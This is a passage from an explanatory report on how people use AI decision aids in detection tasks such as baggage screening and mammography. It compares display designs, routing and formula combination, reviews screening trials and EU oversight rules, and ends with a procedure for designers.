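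In the baggage experiment, fifteen screeners and fifteen students could switch at any time between no help, a red frame around the whole bag and a frame around the suspicious object. The students mostly preferred the frame around the object, while three of the screeners used no help.

Students correctly located 57% of the targets with the aid, compared with 42% without it. Screeners located 78% with the aid and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People chose their own level of help, so the experiment can't show how much of the students' gain came from the location marks. For example, the most determined or least confident students may have chosen the most help.

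The 16-line experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe is better evidence because it compared the two kinds of cue directly. It found that only the location cue helped. So location cues are probably worth having when people mainly struggle to find the target, but not when the target is in plain view.

### Showing marks only on request

Designers could limit the harm from wrong marks by showing marks only when people ask for them. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with 19 people who had no training in reading mammograms. In one session, they judged 1,000 images with the aid's boxes visible from the start. In another, they first judged each of 1,000 images without boxes, and could then ask to see the boxes before giving a final answer.

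One image in ten contained a cancer. The aid put a box around the cancer in 60% of these images, marked the wrong area in 20% and marked nothing in the other 20%. It also put a box on a quarter of the images without cancer.

When people had to ask for the boxes, their false alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%, but they missed 32% of the cancers instead of 26%. On 1,000 images with 100 cancers, that would mean 117 fewer false alarms and six more missed cancers. Boxes on request would be better only if a miss did less than about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Average d' was the same either way, so people were equally good at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

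People chose to see the boxes on only 34% of images. They did so slightly more often when there was a cancer, but the difference could be due to chance. The lower false alarm rate seems to have come mainly from seeing fewer incorrect boxes. When people asked for the boxes on a healthy image and one appeared, they raised more false alarms than when boxes appeared automatically, possibly because they had asked about images that already looked suspicious.

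An aid that appears only on request is most useful to people who know when they need help. Kunar notes that two earlier studies found more benefit from marks shown on request. In one, targets were common. In the other, people earned points for good performance, which may have encouraged them to consult the aid more often. Kunar's sessions lasted about two hours, and she discarded 14% of the responses because they were too fast or too slow. Some of her participants may therefore have asked for little help because they wanted to finish.

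### Judging first and seeing the marks afterwards

In Kunar's second experiment, 20 people always saw the aid's output, either from the start or after a first judgement that they could then change. They missed 21% of the cancers when they judged first and 29% when the aid's boxes were there from the start. False alarms did not clearly differ between the two conditions. The first judgement took 1.25 seconds on average, and the second took another 0.52 seconds.

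The extra time would matter more in a clinic. If the second judgement slowed a radiologist by the same proportion, it would add about 12 seconds to a 30-second mammogram reading, or more than 30 hours over 10,000 mammograms. The exact figure is unreliable because it is based on novices who glanced at single images, but any second look takes time that a radiologist could spend on other cases.

When the box was in the wrong place, people missed far fewer cancers if they had judged the image before the box appeared. But when the box was on the cancer, judging first led them to miss more, 11% compared with 6%. Kunar suggests that people were reluctant to change their first answer, even when the aid had found something they had overlooked.

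The best order therefore depends on the aid. If people responded to each kind of image as they did in this experiment, showing boxes from the start would be better once the aid correctly marked more than about 74% to 85% of the cancers, depending on how Kunar averaged the miss rates. If a hospital replaced a mediocre aid with a better one but still held the boxes back at first, people could miss more cancers than if it showed them from the start.

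Some of the benefit may also come from how the answers were scored. Participants reported whether there was a cancer but not where it was. Someone who had overlooked the cancer and then saw a box on harmless tissue could switch to "present" and be credited with finding it. Kunar thinks people took such boxes as a sign that they had missed something, because they gave their second answers too quickly to have searched the image again. In a clinic, a doctor who followed up the wrong area might still not find the cancer. Average d' was again the same in both conditions, which is another reason for caution.

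People who know that an aid will check their work may also search less thoroughly at first. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks to appear later covered less of the image in their first search than people without an aid. Her own experiment doesn't rule this out, because everyone in it had an aid.

Kunar notes that US rules have required radiologists to read mammograms alone before consulting detection software, and she recommends the same order for all clinics. Her results justify further tests with radiologists, but not yet a general rule. The order seems to matter less when an aid gives its answer in text, since it made little difference in the simulated search for knives.

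### Combining the evidence for the user

With any of these changes, people still have to combine several pieces of evidence themselves. The aid that McCarley and colleagues tested in their military identification task did this for them, optimally combining a set of readings on visual scales with the share of contacts of each type.

The aid improved people's cutoffs and also helped them combine readings that changed during a trial. This supports the idea that people often know which way to move a cutoff but not how far, and that an aid can show them how far.

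Such an aid is easier to build for scale readings than for X-rays. The aid had all the readings and combined them perfectly, so nobody could do better than to follow it. But a radiologist may see something the software has missed, so a system would need the radiologist's opinion, and how sure they were of it, to calculate the best joint answer.

### Warnings, training and feedback

Teaching people about their own behaviour may help when changing the screen does not. In Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, 40 people searched 400 mammograms, half of which contained a mass. The aid correctly marked 60% of the masses. Half of the participants read beforehand that the aid's marks greatly helped people find cancers, and the other half read that the marks could make them miss a cancer, but this warning made no difference.

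In a second experiment, Kunar and Watson used stronger statements, telling one group to use the marks and warning the other to ignore them. The group told to ignore the marks raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer masses when the mark was in the wrong place. They still benefited when the mark was right, probably because a bright red box is hard to ignore completely. In a third experiment, only 10% of the images contained a target. The warning again reduced false alarms, but it did not reduce misses.

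The last result is the most relevant to screening, where targets are rare and misses are the more serious error. However, part of the warning's apparent effect may be due to the other group's instructions to use the marks. The same warning about a very accurate aid could make people disregard good answers, as the accuracy figures in Kunar and colleagues' experiment may have done.

There is less evidence about longer training. The physicians in Pakistan had completed AI training and were still influenced by bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the training.

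Feedback on each decision doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Even with feedback, the volunteers in the dot experiments performed worse than the aid alone, and Gegoff and colleagues' participants accepted many wrong recommendations. Feedback may have helped to some extent, but none of these experiments had a comparison group without it.

Feedback about disagreements might be more useful. In the earlier example of a person with a d' of 2 and an aid with a d' of 3, a summary after each session could show the person that the aid was right in 73% of their disagreements. Most people would struggle to work this out from feedback on single trials. The summary could also show how often the person was right when they had felt sure, so that they would learn when to overrule the aid. Researchers would have to test such summaries by comparing people's accuracy with and without them, and then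 checking whether any gain lasted after the summaries stopped.

| Change | Fault it targets | Evidence | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer format for ratings | People can't interpret the strength of a cue | No difference in three dot experiments | None established |
| Stating the aid's hit rate | People misjudge its accuracy | More false alarms and no fewer misses | People may ignore a weak but useful aid |
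| Showing the aid's calculation | People can't tell good advice from bad | Correct use of good advice rose from 88% to 94% in a vehicle task | No better at rejecting bad advice |
| Messages only on flagged images | An explicit "no" discourages searching | Fewer misses among students | No clear change in false alarms |
| Location marks | People fail to find the target | Students located 57% of targets instead of 42%, but chose their own level of help | More misses elsewhere in the image |
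| Marks on request | Wrong marks cause false alarms | False alarms fell from 30% to 17% | Misses rose from 26% to 32% |
| Judging before seeing marks | Marks distract from the search | Misses fell from 29% to 21%, with no change in d' | Extra time, and more misses when the mark is right |
| Combining readings for the user | People combine evidence badly and shift cutoffs too little | Better cutoffs, and better use of changing readings | The user has little to add |
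| Strong warning about errors | People follow wrong marks | Fewer false alarms, but fewer misses only when targets were common | People may disregard a good aid |

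## Dividing decisions between person and machine

A clearer display or a stronger warning leaves every decision to the person. An organisation can instead change who decides, or use a formula to combine the person's judgement with the aid's. The table compares five arrangements for the earlier example of a person with a d' of 2 and an unbiased aid with a d' of 3.

| Arrangement | Trials correct | Inefficiency it removes | Risk it adds |
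|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 84.1% | Nobody can misuse an aid | Targets that only the aid would find go undetected |
| Aid alone | 93.3% | Nobody can overrule the aid's right answers | Nobody corrects its wrong ones |
| Person advised by the aid | 94.9% at best, about 90% in the dot experiments | The person can correct some of the aid's errors | The person gives the aid the wrong weight, or searches less |
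| Aid decides when confident, person decides the rest | 95.6% | People spend no time on cases the aid handles well | No person sees the aid's confident errors |
| Formula combines independent judgements | 96.4% | Nobody has to weigh the evidence in their head | The formula goes wrong if errors overlap or the aid changes |

Routing by confidence requires an aid that rates the strength of its evidence. Here, it works like the simple rule for using ratings in the dot experiments, except that the person sees only the 14% of cases in which the aid's rating is below about 0.5. With a formula, the person judges every case and says how sure they are, and a computer adds the person's evidence to the aid's.

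If the person gives only a yes or no, the best formula is almost the same as the routing rule and has the same accuracy, so the organisation would gain nothing by having the person judge every case. All of this depends on ratings that reflect the true odds, which real software does not always provide.

### When weighing advice does not help

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, argue that considering an aid's advice helps only people who can tell when the aid, or their own judgement, is likely to be wrong. The paper dates from the late 1980s, although it went online much later. In its main example, an aid is right 70% of the time and its user 60%. The user thinks about each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but is no more likely to accept good advice than bad. Thinking about the advice takes time, so after rejecting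 it the user is right only 40% of the time:

share correct = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55

The user would do better to ignore the aid, and better still to follow its advice every time. Lost time is only part of the problem, because even if the user were still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, overall accuracy would be 65%, below the aid's 70%.

Lehner and colleagues then suppose that the user accepts 70% of the right advice and only 30% of the wrong advice. Accuracy rises to 66%, better than the user alone but worse than the aid. Half of the advice this user rejects is right, but only 40% of their replacement answers are. To beat the aid, the user would have to accept more than 78% of the right advice and reject more than 78% of the wrong advice.

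The condition is simpler for yes-no decisions, where rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. A person then improves on the aid only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. For the ideal user in the d' example, the aid is wrong in more than 70% of those cases. The volunteers in the dot experiments did worse than their aid, so they must have overruled more right answers than wrong ones.

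The ideal user doesn't need to know the aid's weaknesses, because strong evidence of their own that contradicts the aid is a good reason to think it is wrong. Lehner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a user who can predict with 70% accuracy whether they would solve a problem correctly. This user solves the problems they expect to get right, hands the rest to the aid and is right on 74% of the problems overall.

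The argument applies most strongly to an aid that is far better than its user. Lehner and colleagues consider an aid that solves every problem the user can solve, so rejecting its advice can never help. Even if the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, and loses no time considering it, the success rate is 67%, compared with 70% for the aid alone. With the same loss of time as before, it would be 61%.

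Few aids are better than the person on every case, but the result hardly changes if the person is occasionally right when the aid is wrong. If a person with a d' of 1 makes perfect use of a 96% reliable aid, their accuracy exceeds the aid's by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The results for reliable aids and hard tasks in *Leaving money on the table* suggest that imperfect use can lower accuracy by far more than this.

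The trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues may be a real example. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. However, these were written cases, so the scores don't cover examining a patient or deciding what to ask.

### The average result across experiments

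*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone.

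People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

That may be true, but people who always give aids too little weight would produce the same pattern. In the earlier calculations, a person who made only half of the best shift did better than either the person or the aid alone when the aid was the weaker of the two, but slightly worse than the aid alone when the aid was the stronger.

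Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study in which judgement about when to trust the AI does seem to have mattered. People classified images of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In a yes-no task with independent errors, even optimal weighting would have given only about 86%. Some participants saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on each type of image, which may have helped them recognise its likely errors. In the same researchers' test with fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

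Newer AI systems have not removed the shortfall. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI and extracted the results of 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 without outliers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected mistakes. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models and simulated aids, so it covers few detection aids like those in the dot and baggage experiments.

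In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because they compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. Their 2024 analysis included only three experiments that fixed the division of labour in advance, too few to show whether doing so helped.

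There is more support for combining judgements by formula. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements as well documented. A formula can also correct two errors. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its predictions as independent of their own judgements.

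*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever* attributes the negative average partly to experiments that give people little chance to learn. Better chances to learn might help, although feedback after every trial was not enough in the dot experiments.

### Routing and independent reading in breast screening

Breast screening provides the largest tests of these arrangements. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports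 that screening with AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers than standard screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results. It focuses on interval cancers, which screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its aim of showing that AI does not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not establish the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline.

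Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (about 338 instead of 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93). Most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early could still save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

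MASAI is good evidence that a programme can safely use AI scores to reduce double reading. It can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing and how much from the marks. Because no group's scans were read by the AI alone, it also can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

The MASAI score expresses how likely cancer is, not how certain the AI is. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues that used certainty. The researchers applied an AI to 41,469 past examinations, choosing thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. The AI was certain about 38% of the examinations and would have decided these alone. For the rest, the researchers used the radiologists' original decisions. This combined strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard double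 reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9.

In the half used for testing, the AI would have confidently cleared one woman whose cancer the radiologists had found. One of the two radiologists who first read her mammogram had also judged it normal.

Cancer would remain rare among the examinations left for radiologists. The AI in this study removed clear cancers as well as clearly healthy images, and the cancer rate was similar among the examinations it was uncertain about (8.6 per 1,000) and those it was certain about (9.8 per 1,000). The radiologists had made their decisions years earlier, with the easy cases still in their workload. Only a trial can show whether they would read as accurately if most of their cases were difficult.

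The AITIC trial tested a more drastic form of routing, in which AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. Researchers applied both standard reading and the AI strategy to mammograms from 31,301 women, according to cancer.fr. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy reduced the workload by 63.6%. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it increased cancers found by 15% and recalls by nearly 15%.

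Clearing examinations can't find extra cancers, so the gain must have come from what the AI contributed to the examinations that weren't cleared. A lower cutoff for recall probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Lowering the cutoff usually adds recalls that are less likely to find cancer, but here the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

The threshold for automatically clearing an examination may depend on the desired workload as much as on the AI's accuracy. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a simulation that automatically cleared examinations with a score of 3 or below. Its designers chose that threshold because it would remove about half of the examinations.

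Other programmes keep the AI's answer hidden until the radiologists have given theirs. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the AI acted as a third reader, and any examination it scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this was better than conventional reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two or three senior readers reviewed examinations that only the AI would have recalled.

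These arrangements prevent the AI from narrowing the first readers' search, but they save no reading time and add the work of reviewing the AI's suggestions. The senior readers in GEMINI saw the areas the AI had marked, so automation bias could still affect their decisions.

### The case for keeping a person

Accuracy on a test set does not measure everything a person contributes. A radiologist may know that a patient has felt a lump, or may have older images that the software did not receive. This new evidence can improve a decision more than a second opinion on the same image, so it may justify involving a person even if the aid is much better at reading images.

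People may also recognise that a case is unlike anything the aid's designers planned for. Routing doesn't provide the same protection, because an aid can be confident but wrong about an unfamiliar case. Verboom notes that deep neural networks, the type of software behind most current image analysis, tend to be overconfident.

Some reasons for involving a person don't depend on accuracy. A patient may want someone to explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Verboom reports that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Under her strategy, the AI alone would make 19% of the recall decisions. A radiologist could review all of these with little extra work, since they are only four or five examinations in every 1,000.

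None of these reasons requires a person to make every final decision while seeing the aid's answer. A radiologist with extra information can record a judgement before seeing the aid's, and a clinic can have people read images from new equipment until it has tested the aid on such images. But a person who approves whatever the aid recommends provides little protection, even if their name is on the decision.

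### Noticing that an aid has deteriorated

A person who works with an aid every day might also notice that it has become less accurate. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed how well 60 people did this while inspecting smartphone screens for scratches. Participants first learned an aid's reliability, which was either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and they pressed a button if they thought it had declined. The table shows the fitted model's estimate of the chance that a typical participant would have pressed the button by the end.

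| Drop in reliability | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues found that a more reliable aid had to deteriorate more before people reported it. After 100 trials, people had a 50% chance of reporting a drop of 4.6 percentage points if the aid started at 90% reliability, and 2.5 points if it started at 75%. They suggest that people dismiss a good aid's early errors as chance.

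However, this comparison mixes people's sensitivity to a decline with their cutoff for reporting one. People were more willing to report a decline in the 75% aid even when there was none. If we treat those reports as false alarms, the d' for detecting a 10-point drop is about 1.8 with the 75% aid and 2.9 with the 90% aid. People were therefore better at noticing a decline in the more reliable aid, but more cautious about reporting it. The difference in sensitivity makes sense, because a 10-point drop doubles the errors of the 90% aid but increases those of the 75% aid by only 40%.

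People were slow at first to notice that the aid had become less reliable. After 20 trials, a person had only about a 14% chance of reporting even a 10-point drop, according to the model. The task was also easier than it would be at work, because participants knew that the aid might decline, had just learned its normal reliability and checked each of its answers.

A radiologist would have much less evidence that an AI had become less accurate. If a year's mammograms included about 70 cancers and the share that the AI marked fell from 90% to 80%, it would leave only seven more unmarked, and the radiologist would miss some of those too. One radiologist could hardly notice the change, so the programme has to combine results from many readers.

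Such monitoring is already necessary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. When researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it influence care, the new data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the AI's threshold.

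### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much, and requires providers to enable these people to remain aware of it, especially if the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

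These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Those products included medical devices when the Act passed in 2024.

Article 14's awareness requirement is modest, since even a strong warning about an aid's errors did not reduce misses when targets were rare. The article also doesn't mention the opposite error, giving a good aid too little weight, and it sets no standard for how accurate the person and the system must be together. An organisation could comply and still have staff who make more errors than the system would alone.

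### A procedure for designers

Designers can choose how to divide decisions by measuring the people and the aid separately on the same cases. This shows how far their errors overlap, which affects every forecast of how well they will perform together. People should also state how sure they are, so that designers can later test a formula for combining their judgments with the aid's without collecting new data. If misses do more harm than false alarms, designers should compare arrangements by total harm instead of the number of errors.

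The next step is to predict how well the person and the aid will perform together. The optimal contingent cutoff gives the upper limit for a binary aid, and the coin flip rule gives a cautious forecast. For the person with a d' of 2 and the aid with a d' of 3, these are 94.9% and 88.7%, while the aid alone scores 93.3%. Having the aid advise the person instead of deciding alone could therefore raise accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points and might well lower it by 4.6. If the upper limit is barely above what the better of the two achieves alone, as with very unequal pairs, designers should consider routing, a formula or the aid alone before they spend money on a better display.

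A forecast cannot replace a test with the people who will use the aid. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of reliance, and 20 of them tested novices. During the test, the aid should make errors at its real rate and on realistic cases, because users who see too many errors may learn to distrust it. If designers need extra targets to measure misses, they should also run a trial at the true prevalence, because people search differently when targets are rare.

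A person using an aid should be compared with whichever does better alone, the person or the aid. Researchers often leave out this comparison, and only 54 of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* measured the AI by itself. The comparison also needs enough cases. If the aided person and the aid disagree on 10% of cases, a study needs roughly 900 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between them. Rare targets require far more. The MASAI trial included more than 100,000 women and still could not establish whether interval cancers had become less common.

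Designers should repeat the measurements whenever the aid, the equipment or the population changes. Between tests, checking a sample of the cases that the aid has cleared reveals little when targets are rare. If one cleared mammogram in 1,300 shows cancer, a sample of 1,000 will contain fewer than one cancer on average. A programme can learn more by regularly running the aid on a set of known cancers and tracking the share of images it marks in routine use. A sudden change in that share can reveal a problem within days, long before anyone knows which women had cancer.
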